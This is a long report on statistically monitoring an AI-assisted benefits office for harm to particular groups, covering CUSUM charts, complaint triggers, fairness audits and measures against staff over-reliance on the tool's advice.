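Refusals may be a better baseline than claims, because people seldom complain about an approval. If the group makes 8% of claims but receives 16% of refusals, and its members complain no more readily than anyone else, the figure is about 1 in 350. The office should be careful with this adjustment, though, because the tool's errors may be why the group receives so many refusals.

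The result is less surprising still if the office looked at many groups before finding one that stood out. With 20 groups of this size, the chance of a cluster in at least one of them could be as high as one in 260. If the office also allows for the possibility that each group complains twice as readily, that chance could be as high as one in 24.

These calculations treat complaints as independent. If one adviser noticed a problem and sent in all four, the count overstates the statistical evidence. The adviser may still have found a real fault, so the office should ask what it is.

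An office can base its rule for investigating on how many false alarms it will accept. If it makes T comparisons a year and will accept A false alarms, each comparison can have a false-alarm probability of at most A ÷ T. For example, an office that compares 20 groups every quarter makes 80 comparisons a year. If it accepts one false alarm a year, the limit is 1 ÷ 80, or 1.25%.

For a group that makes a share s of claims and may complain r times as readily as others, the expected share of complaints is q = rs ÷ (rs + 1 − s). Out of n upheld complaints, the trigger is the smallest number k for which the probability of k or more from the group is within the limit:

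P(X ≥ k) = sum from j = k to n of [n! ÷ (j! (n − j)!)] × qʲ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ A ÷ T

For a group with 8% of claims that may complain twice as readily, the rule gives these triggers:

| Upheld complaints in the quarter | Expected from the group | Number that triggers an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 8 |

Four out of five is therefore enough, even after allowing for 20 groups and a greater readiness to complain, but two out of two is not. The office should choose its groups before looking at the complaints, because almost any handful of people will have something in common.

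An investigation could consist of full checks on 50 of the group's recent claims that involve the same kind of evidence, which would take 12.5 hours. At the earlier valuation of 300 staff minutes per wrong decision, preventing three wrong decisions would justify that time. Finding the redundancy fault a quarter earlier would prevent about 280, so an investigation would be worthwhile even with a 1% chance of finding such a fault. Judged by staff time alone, the office could accept far more than one false alarm a year, though staff may stop taking alarms seriously if most of them are false.

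The rule works only if someone sees all the complaints together. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the benefits agency identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials. It also recommended that managers have a process for reviewing and responding to feedback from frontline staff. An outside regulator may not notice the pattern. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported accusations that the UK's regulator had ignored thousands of data protection complaints.

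The rule also depends on people complaining. If 5% of the 1,125 people whose claims were wrongly refused complain successfully, the office will have three upheld complaints from the group in about three weeks. If only 0.05% do, which is the share of Robodebt's false debts that reached the tribunal, that will take more than five years. An office whose claimants seldom complain has to look for the errors itself, through continuous statistical monitoring of its decisions.

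## How can monitoring detect gradual harm to one group?

Suppose payroll firms introduce a new payslip layout, and the benefits office's error rate on claims from former agency workers rises from 5% to 7.5%. This group makes 8% of all claims, and the error rate for everyone else stays at 5%. The overall error rate rises only to 5.2%. On a 900-claim day, the office makes about 47 wrong decisions instead of 45. Over 250 working days, it makes about 450 more wrong decisions, all on former agency workers' claims.

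Blind re-reviews of a random sample of claims would take far too long to reveal harm to one group in the overall error rate. To have an 80% chance of telling an error rate of 5.2% from one of 5%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the office would need about 75,000 re-reviews, which would take 14 years at 100 a week. The office therefore has to track each group's error rate separately.

### What else hides the harm

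An office can count only the wrong decisions it finds out about. A later audit may show that it approved a claim by mistake, but a claimant it wrongly refused may never challenge the decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem, known as selective labels, in courts and banks. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns how that person would have behaved on bail. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. The paper cites research showing that tests on only approved applicants misrepresent how accurate and fair a lending model is for all applicants.

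*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that never occur. A blind re-review can usually establish whether a refused claimant was entitled to a benefit, if the file contains the evidence. But a refused borrower never had a loan, so there is no repayment record to review. The paper considers using a second model to predict such missing outcomes, but a model trained only on approved applicants may be wrong about refused ones.

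Staff can also change the outcome by acting on the advice. If a hospital tool correctly warns that a patient will deteriorate and treatment prevents it, the warning looks like a mistake in the records. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) proposes a study period after launch to learn which patients staff treat, so that later monitoring can give extra weight to the kinds of cases where treatment tends to hide whether the warning was correct.

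A badly chosen outcome measure can hide harm even when no data are missing. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues found that a widely used health algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill White patients. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, explain that the algorithm used the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need, and that its overall performance figures did not reveal the problem. A benefits office would make a similar mistake if it measured errors by successful appeals, because a group that seldom appeals would appear well served.

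A group's error rate can also rise because its mix of claims changes. Suppose the office gets 4% of simple claims wrong and 10% of complicated ones. If complicated claims grow from a sixth of the group's claims to seven-twelfths, its error rate rises from 5% to 7.5%, even though the office handles each kind as before. Adjusting for the mix would account for the rise, but the office would still have decided a larger share of the group's claims wrongly. It should therefore look at both the adjusted and unadjusted rates.

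Sometimes the office does not know who belongs to the group. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to select requests for advance benefit payments that staff should check for fraud. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), could test only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the people flagged by the model had answered the department's optional equality questionnaire. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports Amnesty International's criticism that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

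With only one protected characteristic, DWP also could not examine combinations. Suppose 28% of claimants are former agency workers, 28% are paid weekly, and 8% are both, and the harm falls only on that 8%. If their rate rose from 5% to 7.5%, the rate among all former agency workers would rise to only about 5.7%, as would the rate among all claimants paid weekly.

### A running total of evidence

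CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from factory quality control that the statistician E. S. Page described in 1954. It keeps a running total of evidence that an error rate has risen from an acceptable level, p0, to an unacceptable one, p1. After each blind re-review, the office changes the total by one of two amounts:

- for a wrong outcome, it adds ln(p1 ÷ p0);
- for a correct outcome, it adds ln((1 − p1) ÷ (1 − p0)), which is negative.

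To get each amount, the office divides the outcome's probability at the higher rate by its probability at the lower rate, then takes the logarithm. If the total would fall below zero, the office sets it to zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit, h.

With p0 at 5% and p1 at 7.5%, a wrong decision adds 0.405 to the total and a correct one subtracts 0.027, so about 15 correct decisions cancel one wrong one. Suppose the total starts at zero and the first re-review finds a wrong decision, raising the total to 0.405. Ten correct decisions lower it to 0.139, and another wrong one raises it to 0.544. After 20 more correct decisions it is at 0.011, and the next correct one returns it to zero.

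The floor at zero makes the method useful for detecting changes that start late. Without it, a long period of good results would build up a large negative total, and a new problem would have to cancel that total before anyone noticed it.

Suppose the office re-reviews 45 of the group's claims a week and sets h at 4. Leaving the floor aside, the total falls by an average of 0.228 a week when the error rate is 5% and rises by 0.258 a week when it is 7.5%. Dividing 4 by 0.258 gives an alarm after 15.5 weeks. The true average is shorter, because the floor stops runs of good luck from taking the total below zero. The standard approximations allow for this:

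average re-reviews before a true alarm ≈ (h + e⁻ʰ − 1) ÷ d1

average re-reviews before a false alarm ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) ÷ d0

Here d1 is the average rise per re-review at the higher error rate, 0.00574, and d0 is the average fall at the lower one, 0.00506. The results are 526 re-reviews (just under 12 weeks) and about 9,800 re-reviews (4.2 years).

These formulas ignore that the last wrong outcome usually takes the total slightly past the limit. A calculation that follows the actual steps gives about 550 re-reviews before a true alarm, still roughly 12 weeks, and 11,500 before a false one, or nearly five years. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* (Sibanda and Sibanda, 2007) gives simulated averages for an increase in the smaller-limit chart for first-time mothers, and the same calculation comes within 3% of them.

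During the 12-week delay, the office still makes about 110 more wrong decisions about former agency workers than it would have made at the old rate. A slow rise takes longer to detect than a sudden one. The total tends to climb only if the true error rate is above about 6.2%, and a rate that rises steadily from 5% to 7.5% over a year takes about 24 weeks to reach that level. The 5.7% rate in the example of two combined traits is below that level, so a chart for either trait alone would probably not raise an alarm.

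Sibanda and Sibanda applied the method to records from an English maternity unit. They looked for a rise in the share of newborns with low Apgar scores, which are quick ratings of a baby's condition after birth. They set the expected rates from births in 2001 to 2004 and then went through the 2005 births in order. The charts raised four alarms for rising rates, one of them based on only four babies with low scores among 393 births. In 2005, 0.67% of babies had low scores, compared with 0.44% in the earlier years.

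Some of the four alarms may still have been false. Sibanda and Sibanda chose a low limit of 1 because they considered a missed rise worse than a false alarm. Based on their simulated averages, one or two false alarms for a rise would be normal in a year with no change, so someone had to find out whether care had become worse.

### Quarterly tests, moving averages and betting

A simpler method is to count the wrong outcomes every quarter. Thirteen weeks of re-reviews give 585 results for the group, of which about 29 would be wrong at the old rate. If the office investigates whenever it finds 39 or more, it will have a false alarm about once in five or six years, similar to the CUSUM. The office will have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate to 7.5% that lasts the whole quarter. Detection takes about 16 weeks on average, a month longer than with the CUSUM.

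That difference is modest, and a quarterly count is easier to explain to managers. CUSUM has a bigger advantage when the rise is large. If the group's error rate jumped to 15%, the running total would reach the limit in about two weeks, while the quarterly count would not show the rise until the quarter ended.

The office should compare every quarter with the same fixed baseline, not with the quarter before. If the rate climbs from 5% to 7.5% over a year, it rises by about 0.6 percentage points a quarter, but chance alone typically moves the difference between two quarters by about 1.3 points. Each comparison with the previous quarter would probably look normal, and the office would accept a slightly worse rate as its new standard each time.

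A moving average of the last 13 weeks can raise an alarm before a quarter ends. But if the office checks it every week and keeps the trigger at 39, the rate of false alarms would more than double, because there are many more opportunities for a high count to occur by chance. The office could raise the trigger to compensate, but it would then detect real changes later.

Some newer tests remain valid however often someone looks at the results. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes them as a form of gambling. Suppose the office starts with an imaginary £1 and bets on each re-review that the error rate is above 5%. Each wrong outcome multiplies its money by 1.5, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.974. If the rate is 5%, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches £20 is at most one in 20. Reaching £20 is therefore good evidence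 that the rate is above 5%.

The logarithms of 1.5 and 0.974 are the amounts used in the CUSUM example, so this simple version of the bet is a CUSUM without the floor. It works well for harm present from the start. But after two years at 5%, the logarithm of the money would have fallen to about −24, and if the rate then rose to 7.5%, it would take about 92 weeks to return to zero. Practical versions adapt the size of the bet, which reduces this loss.

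A betting test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, while a CUSUM will eventually raise one if it runs long enough. *E-detectors* (2022) combines features of both methods in CUSUM-like alarms. These guarantee a minimum average time between false alarms even if the results are not independent, for example because one caseworker makes the same mistake several times in a week.

### False alarms across many groups

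An office that watches 20 groups, each with 45 re-reviews a week and h at 4, will have a false alarm in one group or another every 11 weeks by the standard approximation, or every 13 weeks by the fuller calculation. Raising h makes false alarms rarer but delays true ones:

| h | Average delay after a rise to 7.5% | Time between false alarms, one group | Time between false alarms, 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
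| 4 | 12 weeks | 4.9 years | 13 weeks |
| 5 | 16 weeks | 14 years | 36 weeks |
| 6 | 20 weeks | 39 years | 1.9 years |
| 7 | 24 weeks | 106 years | 5.3 years |

Setting h at 7 would make false alarms across all 20 groups about as rare as they would be for a single group with h at 4. However, about 210 extra wrong decisions would accumulate before a true alarm, instead of 110. The lower limit is usually the better choice, because investigating its four false alarms a year would take only about 50 hours.

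In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) show that correcting for tests on many groups can add little delay to detection, because the evidence required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. They replayed US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, and tested 29 groups defined by age and sex. Their betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, which had arrived by 23 March 2021.

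The replay had some advantages over live monitoring because Dai and colleagues already knew to look for myocarditis as a side effect. They also point out that when two groups are harmed equally, their tests detect the harm in the larger group first, so a small, badly treated group may wait longest for an alarm.

Another approach limits the share of alarms that are false. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) recommend such methods for organisations that run many monitors at once. This approach suits an office that can tolerate one or two false alarms in every ten it investigates.

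All these figures hold only if the expected error rate is right. *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* compares charts that adjust for the mix of cases with charts that do not. For one type of chart set to detect a 50% rise in the odds, the target was an average of one false alarm every 400 observations. The adjusted version came very close, but the unadjusted version averaged one every 267 to 443 observations, depending on the mix.

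A risk-adjusted CUSUM uses a separate expected rate for each kind of claim, so that an error on a simple claim counts for more than an error on a complicated one. But this needs good data on what makes a claim difficult. Sibanda and Sibanda tried to model each mother's risk, but the model fitted badly, so they ran separate charts for first-time mothers and other mothers. Even a well-adjusted chart may need a new alarm limit when the population changes. In *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, Wittenberg (2022) examined more than 100,000 scenarios based on heart surgery and found that the number of false alarms depended on the patients' average risk.

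Borrowing a limit from elsewhere is also risky. Roy and colleagues tested a CUSUM on the gap in error rates between groups of simulated patients. False alarms and missed changes depended much more on the set of patients than on the disease the model predicted, and a limit tuned on one set did not work reliably on another. Because the patients were simulated, the failure rates may not apply to real organisations, but the benefits office should at least test its limit on its own past records.

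### Small groups

The table is based on 45 re-reviews a week for every group. For 20 separate groups, that means 900 a week, which would take 62.5% of the office's working time. In practice the groups overlap, so a re-review of a 58-year-old former agency worker can count towards the charts for both that age group and agency workers. But the office's current sample of 100 random claims a week contains only about eight from a group that makes 8% of claims. At that pace, a CUSUM with h at 4 would take about 69 weeks to detect the rise.

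The office can oversample the group by taking 45 of its 100 weekly re-reviews from former agency workers and 55 from everyone else. This takes no extra staff time. To calculate an overall error rate, the office must weight the two parts by their true shares, 8% and 92%. Oversampling also leaves it with less information about other groups, so it needs a reason to choose this one, such as a cluster of complaints or a new document format.

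The office can also pool small groups that might suffer from the same fault, such as everyone whose payslips use the new layout, whatever their job. Pooling by cause can reveal a problem sooner than pooling by demographic group, but it can also hide a problem that affects only one of the pooled groups. If the office combines three equally large groups and the rate rises to 7.5% in only one of them, the combined rate is 5.8%, which is below the 6.2% at which the running total starts to climb.

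When the office does not know which group to watch, it can search for one. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method that looks for subgroups in which a model's performance has fallen unacceptably, then looks for the cause. The paper recommends that people who know the field decide beforehand how large a subgroup and its fall in performance must be to count.

For a very small group, a chart that shows no rise in harm is weak evidence that the group is safe. Roy and colleagues point out that an audit may find no disparity because none exists or because the group was too small to show one, and the result looks the same in both cases. The office should therefore report the smallest rise it could have detected alongside each result. If that is a rise from 5% to 15%, nobody should describe the group as safe.

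### Rates that were unfair from the start

CUSUM detects a departure from the baseline, so a group that was badly treated before monitoring began can have a steady chart. Suppose the redundancy fault had already given one group an error rate of 11% when the office started measuring. If the office used 11% as that group's p0, it would get an alarm only if the error rate rose further.

The office should use the same acceptable error rate (p0) for every group. If p0 is 5%, an error rate of 11% would trigger an alarm in about four weeks. A group with harder claims may need a higher p0, but the office should have to justify the difference by the kind of claim, not by how often it wrongly refused that group's claims in the past.

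The office can also compare two groups' error rates in a single test. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 7.5% error rate from a 5% one, using the usual two-sided test at the 5% significance level, it would need about 1,470 re-reviews from each group. At 45 a week per group, that takes 33 weeks, so it makes sense to run the CUSUM against the common baseline in the meantime.

### Holding data about groups

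To measure errors by ethnicity or disability, the office needs to know who belongs to which group. European and British data protection law treats information on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation as especially sensitive, and an organisation needs a specific legal ground to use it. UK law provides one for monitoring equality of treatment, but that ground does not cover using the data for decisions about a particular person. Age and sex are also personal data, but they are not in this especially sensitive category.

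The office should therefore keep these answers apart from the case files, where neither the tool nor the caseworkers can see them. An analyst can use a code to link the answers to re-review results. A report that two of the three blind claimants in one town had wrong decisions could identify them, so the office can publish results only for larger groups and still investigate smaller ones internally.

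People may also decline to answer. DWP requires answers from at least 70% of claimants before it uses its questionnaire for this kind of analysis, since those who respond may differ from those who do not. This rule is reasonable for published statistics, but a group can go unmonitored for years because its members distrust the agency. Features of the claim, such as the document type or the language of the application, are less sensitive and often closer to the cause, but they are poor substitutes for knowing whether people of one ethnicity are receiving worse decisions.

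### What happens in systems already in use

Few organisations seem to do this kind of monitoring. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US medical regulator had a plan for monitoring after launch. Most of the research so far replays old records, but these replays show that gaps between groups change over time.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models to predict deaths, readmissions and pneumonia after surgery, using records from US veterans' hospitals in 2013. They then checked the models every quarter on operations from 2014 to 2023, for a total of more than 1.7 million operations including the training year. The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and White patients, but its accuracy fell faster for Black patients, so the gap widened.

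For the same model, the gap between men and women widened in accuracy but narrowed in calibration, which is how well predicted risks match actual rates. An organisation therefore has to decide beforehand which kind of error does the most harm. Even with so many operations, Davis and colleagues could not compare patients who were neither Black nor White, because there were too few of them each quarter.

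A gap can also change while the system stays the same. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) studied the home values that Cook County, Illinois, uses to set property taxes. Officials had long valued cheap homes too highly relative to expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes paid more than their share. In the county's southern suburbs, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods between 2017 and 2022, but rose by only about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. Because the official values stayed fixed between reassessments, this uneven rise in prices corrected nearly a fifth of the unfairness before officials changed any values.

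When the county introduced a new machine-learning model, the unfairness fell by about half in Chicago but did not measurably change in the southern suburbs. Anyone who checked only one of the two places would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model. Liu argues that audits should be done when the market changes instead of on a fixed schedule. New York City requires a bias audit of hiring tools every year, while the EU requires a new assessment of a high-risk system only after a substantial modification. The EU also requires providers to collect performance data continuously but does not specify what should trigger a review.

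DWP, for example, assesses its benefits model while using it. In its assessment, claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44 to be referred for a fraud check, but staff were only 0.58 times as likely to confirm the suspicion. People who were not UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to be referred as UK nationals, with no significant difference in how often staff confirmed the suspicion. DWP decided to keep using the model and retrain it. In August 2026, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain closed its inquiry into possible nationality discrimination with no further action, according to IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

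The assessment covers one year as a whole, so it cannot show whether these differences were growing. It also counts a referral as correct if staff refused the payment, even though staff may have been wrong. DWP reduces one source of error by not telling staff which referrals came from the model and by mixing in randomly chosen requests, including some that the model rated low-risk. The random requests also help DWP find fraud that the model missed.

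Some outcomes arrive too late for an early warning. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) replayed data from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The monitor produced no result for the first two years. The paper describes this as a small drawback for a tool that will be used for many years, but two years is a long time for the defendants it scores. Blind re-reviews avoid much of this delay because a second person can decide the case within days.

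### What an alarm should set off

Someone must be responsible for acting on an alarm and have the authority to change how staff use the tool, because an alarm does not fix anything by itself. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring methods, counts an action as a response only if it changes the system or starts a change. In healthcare, it is often unclear who has this responsibility and authority, and the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* takes its title from this problem.

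Sibanda and Sibanda recommend checking the data first, since a coding error can look like a rise in harm. At the benefits office, this means confirming that the re-reviewers still apply the same standard and that the definition of the group has not changed. Meanwhile, caseworkers can fully check any refusal in the group that relies on a payslip, so that fewer claimants are harmed if the alarm is real.

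By the time of a true alarm, the office will have found about 41 wrong decisions in the group. For each one, it can compare the tool's saved recommendation with the blind reviewer's ruling and the caseworker's decision. The rate of wrong outcomes has two parts:

wrong outcomes = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

As before, e is the tool's error rate and c is the catch rate, while w is the share of correct recommendations that staff wrongly reject. On a busy day, e is 6%, c is 17% and w is zero, which gives a rate of 5%.

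If the group's error rate has risen to 7.5%, weaker checking cannot fully explain the rise, because the rate would be only 6% even if caseworkers caught none of the tool's errors. Either the tool is now wrong on about 9% of the group's claims, or caseworkers have started to reject correct recommendations. On a quiet day, when caseworkers catch 62% of the tool's errors, only 2.3% of decisions are wrong. If that catch rate fell to 17%, the number of wrong decisions would more than double without any change in the tool.

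The office should make these comparisons separately for former agency workers and for everyone else. If staff catch fewer errors in both groups, the caseload is a likely cause. If they catch fewer only in claims from former agency workers, they may have stopped questioning a particular document. Planting the same error in test claims for both groups can confirm this, because it keeps the tool's mistake constant.

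When the tool's own error rate has risen, the next step is to run a set of old claims through the current version. If it gets claims wrong that it used to get right, an update has probably damaged it. If it still handles the old claims well but fails on new ones, the claims have changed, as would happen with the new payslip layout.

More than one thing may change at once. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a different type of X-ray machine doubled the share of women the AI would have recalled for further tests. The human readers had also changed over the same years and were recalling fewer healthy women, so comparing the AI with the readers' old results would have mixed up the two changes. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) presents a version of CUSUM that controls false alarms while both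 the model and the way clinicians use it are changing, but someone still has to investigate an alarm to find its cause.

Retraining the tool may be the wrong remedy. DWP's public record of its model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, lists disparities between groups as a reason for retraining. But Davis and colleagues found that updates designed to restore overall performance sometimes narrowed the gaps between groups, sometimes left them unchanged and sometimes widened them. The office should test a new version on the affected group's claims before using it. If the harm comes from staff checking, a new version may not help at all.

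People who have already received wrong decisions also need a correction. The last date on which the running total stood at zero is a rough estimate of when the rise began. The group makes about 4,300 claims in 12 weeks, too many to re-review in full, but the office can find and reopen refusals since that date that involved the new payslip layout. It should then restart the chart at zero and keep p0 at 5%. If it raised p0 to the recent 7.5%, it would be judging the next rise against a rate that already includes the harm.

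## Which changes to the work reduce the problem, and what do they cost?

When an alarm occurs because caseworkers are catching fewer of the tool's errors, the office has to change how they work. It can change how caseworkers receive the tool's advice, or how many claims they handle in the time they have. Experiments on presenting advice differently have had modest and inconsistent results, and some remedies made people check more without improving their decisions. Researchers have tested workload changes less. In the benefits office, though, workload matters more, because a caseworker with two minutes for a claim cannot do much with a warning or an explanation.

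### Deciding before seeing the advice

An office can hide the AI's recommendation until the caseworker has recorded a judgement. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. It should reduce anchoring, because caseworkers base their first judgement on the file rather than the recommendation.

The larger of the two logic-puzzle experiments by Swaroop and colleagues shows what this costs under time pressure:

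| | Time per puzzle | Bad advice followed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 44 seconds | – | 51% |
| Advice first | 41 seconds | 59% | 74% |
| Own answer first | 55 seconds | 44% | 76% |

People who answered before seeing the advice followed less bad advice, but they took a third longer and were not significantly more accurate. At these speeds, they would solve the equivalent of about 17 puzzles in 20 minutes, compared with about 22 for people who saw the advice first. Without a timer, the two arrangements took almost the same time.

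Accuracy may have stayed level because people who have worked out their own answer also reject more good advice. Swaroop and colleagues cite a suggestion that experts may pay less attention to a recommendation once they have decided without it. In an exploratory analysis, answering first helped the half of participants who followed bad advice most often. Their accuracy on hard puzzles under time pressure was 70% when they answered first and 55% when they saw the advice first. Other participants were about as accurate either way and usually faster with the advice first. An organisation could require a first judgement only from staff who over-rely on the tool, but the benefits office has too few known errors per caseworker to identify those staff.

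Forcing functions do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Staff may also dislike the extra step. People often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

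In the benefits office, a first judgement after a two-minute glance would be little better than a guess. Recording one makes more sense for the 194 claims a day that get a full check, because the caseworker reads the evidence anyway. If this added a minute to each check, caseworkers would complete only 180 a day. To catch as many errors as before, they would have to find about 86% of the errors in the claims they check, instead of 80%.

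### Explanations

An explanation of why the tool recommended something should let people notice when the reason is bad, but this seems to depend on how easily they can check the recommendation. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task.

Explanations can also make a system look more competent than it is. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants could change their answer after seeing an AI's estimate, and about half of them also saw which features of the car had influenced it. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI was right only half the time. On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one for 1.0 of the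 12 cars, and from wrong to right for 0.6.

Participants who found the AI more transparent made more switches of both kinds. In the statistical model, perceived transparency itself was associated with fewer harmful switches (a coefficient of −0.255). But participants who found the AI more transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the decision, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches (0.428 combined). The net coefficient was 0.173.

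The experiment is a good reason not to assume that explanations help, but it does not prove that they do harm. Although the researchers assigned the explanations at random, they could not assign how transparent each person found the AI. People inclined to trust it may have both rated it as transparent and followed it. The correlation between receiving explanations and making harmful switches was only 0.105, which chance could explain in a sample of 200.

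A test of explanations with clinicians also had mixed results. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, asked 23 clinicians whether to admit ten invented cancer patients with COVID-19. In two cases the tool wrongly recommended discharge, because it assessed only COVID-19 severity and the patients had other urgent problems. Explanations did not significantly change the clinicians' trust in the tool or their understanding of it. The researchers saw somewhat less automation bias, but also extra effort and more confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. All the clinicians saw the cases with explanations last, so practice may account for part of the difference.

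The most useful explanation for the benefits office would probably show caseworkers the evidence directly. The screen could show "monthly wage: £1,600" beside the line in the employer's letter that the figure came from. A caseworker might then notice the word "redundancy" without opening the file. Suppose this adds a minute to every claim that caseworkers only glance at. The office could then do only 135 full checks on a 900-claim day, but it would correct more errors overall if caseworkers used the extra minute to catch more than about 6% of the errors in the other claims. If they caught a fifth of them, they would correct about 16 errors a day instead of nine.

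### Warnings, responsibility and training

Organisations can also tell staff that the tool makes mistakes, or remind them that they are responsible for the decision. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, compared these approaches in an experiment on personnel selection. The 93 participants, mostly students, played recruiters. For each of two jobs, a dashboard rated ten applicants, and participants had up to ten minutes to choose the best five. Each time, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, and participants could discover this only by opening more detailed pages.

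One group received a basic description of the dashboard. A second group also read that similar systems made errors and that participants should check the dashboard's ratings. The remaining participants read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

For the first job, participants who had read the error warning opened an average of 15.2 detail pages, compared with 8.3 for those who had read only the basic description. The responsibility notice did not significantly increase checking. Neither message significantly increased the number of correct choices, but all groups averaged more than four out of five, so there was little room for improvement. The warned participants rated their own decisions higher (4.26 vs. 3.72 on a five-point scale), so the warning may have made them more confident without making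 them more accurate.

Participants who checked more tended to choose better applicants, but this may be because careful people do both. The ten-minute limit also left them time for extra checks, and caseworkers at the benefits office don't have that time at 900 claims a day. A general warning can only make them move a check from one claim to another. A specific warning, such as "The tool often misreads redundancy letters", would be more useful because caseworkers would know which claims to check.

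Kupfer and colleagues cite flight simulations in which accountability reduced automation bias. They suggest that their own result for responsibility may differ because everyone in the experiment expected to be evaluated. They also cite research in which people performed better when they had to answer for how they reached a decision, but not when they had to answer for its outcome. A manager might therefore do better to ask whether a caseworker read the employer's letter than to count how many of the caseworker's decisions were overturned on appeal.

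Training seems to work better when people experience the system's mistakes. In process-control experiments that Kupfer and colleagues cite, people who had encountered errors during training relied less on the system afterwards. In a flight simulation, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, but participants who had learned about the bias did better. The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan showed that training still has limits.

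A three-hour session for all 12 caseworkers would take 2,160 minutes, in which they could do 166 full checks and correct about eight errors. If the session raised the share of errors that a full check finds from 80% to 85%, the extra corrections would make up for those eight in about 14 busy days. The office needs test claims for monitoring anyway, so it could maintain the effect by telling caseworkers afterwards which ones they got wrong.

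### When others can see who follows the AI

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) found that decisions can get worse when others can see how often staff follow the AI, a change managers might hope would make staff check more carefully. In the field experiment, 450 freelance workers classified blurred images. After each choice, they saw an AI recommendation, which they knew was right 85% of the time, and could switch to it. A personnel specialist then assessed the workers, and the assessment affected their chances of getting better-paid work. For some workers the specialist saw only their accuracy, and for others also how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

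Workers switched to the recommended answer on 30.5% of images when their switching was private and on 26.2% when the specialist could see it. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, about as much as if they had rejected the extra recommendations at random, and they did not get better at recognising bad advice. Telling them that the specialist already knew about their good work record made no difference.

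Their fear of looking bad had some basis. When workers later assessed one another, they penalised three extra switches to the AI slightly more than one wrong answer, even though picking the most accurate partner earned them more.

In the benefits office, 94 of every 100 random overrides would replace a correct recommendation with a wrong decision, so publishing each caseworker's acceptance rate could do considerable harm. Almog's workers formed their own view before they saw the advice, so the effect might differ where staff see the advice immediately.

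### Showing advice only in some cases

An office can withhold the AI's recommendation on cases where the AI is unreliable. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment on predicting reoffending in which people did better when they saw advice only on cases where the AI was more likely than they were to be right. To do this, the office has to know beforehand where the AI is weak.

People may also trust advice more when they see it less often. In Swaroop and colleagues' study, some participants saw advice before answering every puzzle, while others got advice on only some puzzles. Without a timer, the second group followed a larger share of the bad advice they saw before answering. This difference did not appear under time pressure.

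The main drawback of hiding recommendations is the loss of good advice. If the benefits office hid its recommendations on claims from former agency workers, who make 8% of claims, caseworkers would have to decide 72 claims a day from the file. At 15 minutes each, these would take up 72 of the 194 full checks caseworkers have time for each day.

### More time or fewer cases

Limiting each caseworker to 24 claims a day would leave time to check every claim fully, but the office would need 38 caseworkers instead of 12 to handle 900 claims a day. They would correct about 34 more errors a day, and each additional correction would take 271 minutes of checking. The office valued a wrong decision at 300 minutes, so the extra staff would be barely worthwhile, and they would no longer be worthwhile if the tool's error rate fell from 6% to 5%.

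The limit should also account for case size. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) compares a patent application with three claims and ten pages to one with 50 claims and 120 pages. A limit of 24 cases offers no protection if most of them resemble the longer application.

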